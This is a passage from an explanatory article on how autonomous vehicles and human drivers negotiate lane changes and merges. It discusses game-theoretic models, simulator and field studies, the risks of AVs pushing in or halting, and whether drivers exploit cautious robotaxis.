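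The figures for the car behind can also support the opposite conclusion. "Cooperative" drivers in that position braked at up to 3 m/s² on average and slowed by 5 m/s (18 km/h). More people may have braked for AVs because they were willing to make room, or because the AVs left them no choice. The clustering uses only the braking, so it can't separate these two explanations.

Chung and colleagues estimated payoffs by fitting a **quantal response equilibrium**, in which each driver makes errors and correctly allows for the other's errors. They report that people were more consistent (had a higher precision $\lambda$) when dealing with AVs. But they fitted separate payoffs for each kind of encounter, so the comparison is doubtful.

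With the fitted payoffs, the lane-changer faced a social dilemma in about 4% of cases and the car behind in about 11%. In a social dilemma, both drivers do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other or afraid of being exploited. Chung and colleagues hardly ever found the game of chicken, in which each driver wants to push on but a clash is the worst outcome for both. These results can't show how rare the merge game is on real roads, because the data contain only lane changes that went ahead. By then the drivers had mostly settled who would go first, and an AV that gave up because nobody made room would not appear in the data. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method, because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

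### The risk in pushing

Sadigh argues that AVs that influence other drivers are more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The New York experiment supports part of this, since people hesitated less when the AV's intention was clear. One participant found the AV that never yielded easy to deal with because it left them nothing to decide. *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), a study of merging in congestion, also suggests that clear positioning makes a merge more likely to succeed, and that decisive action when time is short can increase the other driver's trust.

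Leading is dangerous if the follower is not paying attention. In the merge game, suppose a share $e$ of mainline drivers are looking at their phones and will keep speed whatever M does. Going is worth $4(1-e) - 10e = 4 - 14e$ to M, and waiting is worth 2 because both kinds of driver keep speed when M waits. M should go only if $e$ is below 1/7, or about 14%. With a crash payoff of −100, the limit falls to about 2%. A planner that assumes every driver will respond would go regardless of $e$ or the crash payoff.

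An AV can test whether a driver is paying attention before it commits to a manoeuvre. In an experiment reported in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, eight people either watched the road or played a game on a phone while an AV nudged towards their lane, braked in front of them or inched into a junction. The AV moved back when the driver seemed distracted. On average, it estimated a 66% probability that a driver was attentive when they were watching the road, and 34% when they were playing the game. It could tell the two conditions apart, but with far less confidence than a safe merge needs.

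An AV that leads successfully can also do harm without a collision, because another vehicle has to brake to make room and the cars behind it may have to brake too.

### The risk in giving way

The opposite fault is easier to find on public roads. *The Halting Problem*, a 2023 paper by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, draws on 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen, 2023). According to Broaddus and colleagues' summary, the cars sometimes failed to yield when they should have, and at other times failed to go when someone yielded to them (Wait/Yield in the merge game).

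The later article *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how drivers use movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and ask for things. A car that stays still after an offer in effect refuses it, and the other driver then has to work out whether it will stay still. The videos show what this looks like but not how often it happens, because people choose what to film and upload.

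A participant in the New York experiment remembered similar encounters with Waymo's cars in San Francisco. The participant would stop to let the Waymo go, and the Waymo would stop too. Both would wait for up to 30 seconds, and then the participant usually went first. This is only one person's memory, but it matches the deadlock that level-k models predict when two level-1 drivers meet.

Some AVs stop for reasons other than negotiating with other road users. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a post about six cars run by Cruise, another robotaxi company, that stood at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes. So many cars stopping together for so long looks more like a technical fault than excessive yielding.

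Those reports are several years old, and robotaxis have since become far more common. Broaddus and colleagues cite 400,000 Waymo trips a week, but in 2026 they still list halting among the unsolved problems. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says computers still struggle with how drivers slow down or speed up to show what they intend. Neither source measures whether today's cars halt less often than those in the videos.

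### Do people take advantage of cautious AVs?

People have reason to go first when they know an AV will yield. In the merge game, local drivers would learn never to make room for a fleet whose cars pushed in on fewer than one merge in five. Drivers can learn such patterns faster with robotaxis than with people, because the cars are easy to recognise and all run similar software. A driver can apply what they learn from one car to the rest.

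Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Participants in Geary and colleagues' simulator merged ahead when they believed that the AV was less aggressive than they were. In one field test that Chung and colleagues review, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was an AV. In another, people behaved differently around an AV only if they could see that it was one. But drivers who follow an AV closely may not be exploiting it, since they may simply expect it to drive smoothly.

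The Waymo lane changes give less support to the idea that drivers learn to bully AVs. A human driver cut in aggressively and the other car made room in 7.9% of encounters with an AV and 9.4% of encounters with another human driver. If drivers had learnt to bully Waymo's cars, the first figure should be higher. However, the recordings date from 2021 or earlier, when fewer drivers had met a robotaxi often enough to learn how it behaves.

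Chung and colleagues also simulated drivers on a grid who repeatedly played the fitted lane-changing games with their neighbours and tended to copy those who did better. Cooperation grew whether AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. The simulation can't show whether people will exploit AVs, because each simulated driver either always cooperated or always defected, and so could not cooperate with people while defecting against AVs.

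The design that has worked best with people lies between the two extremes. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, 21 people swapped lanes in a simulator with an AV set to six different levels of selfishness. Both cars merged faster when the AV balanced its own reward against the human's. The adaptive AV in the New York experiment was also a compromise, and people preferred it to both fixed programs. Neither experiment gave people weeks to learn when the AV would back down, as a regular commute would.
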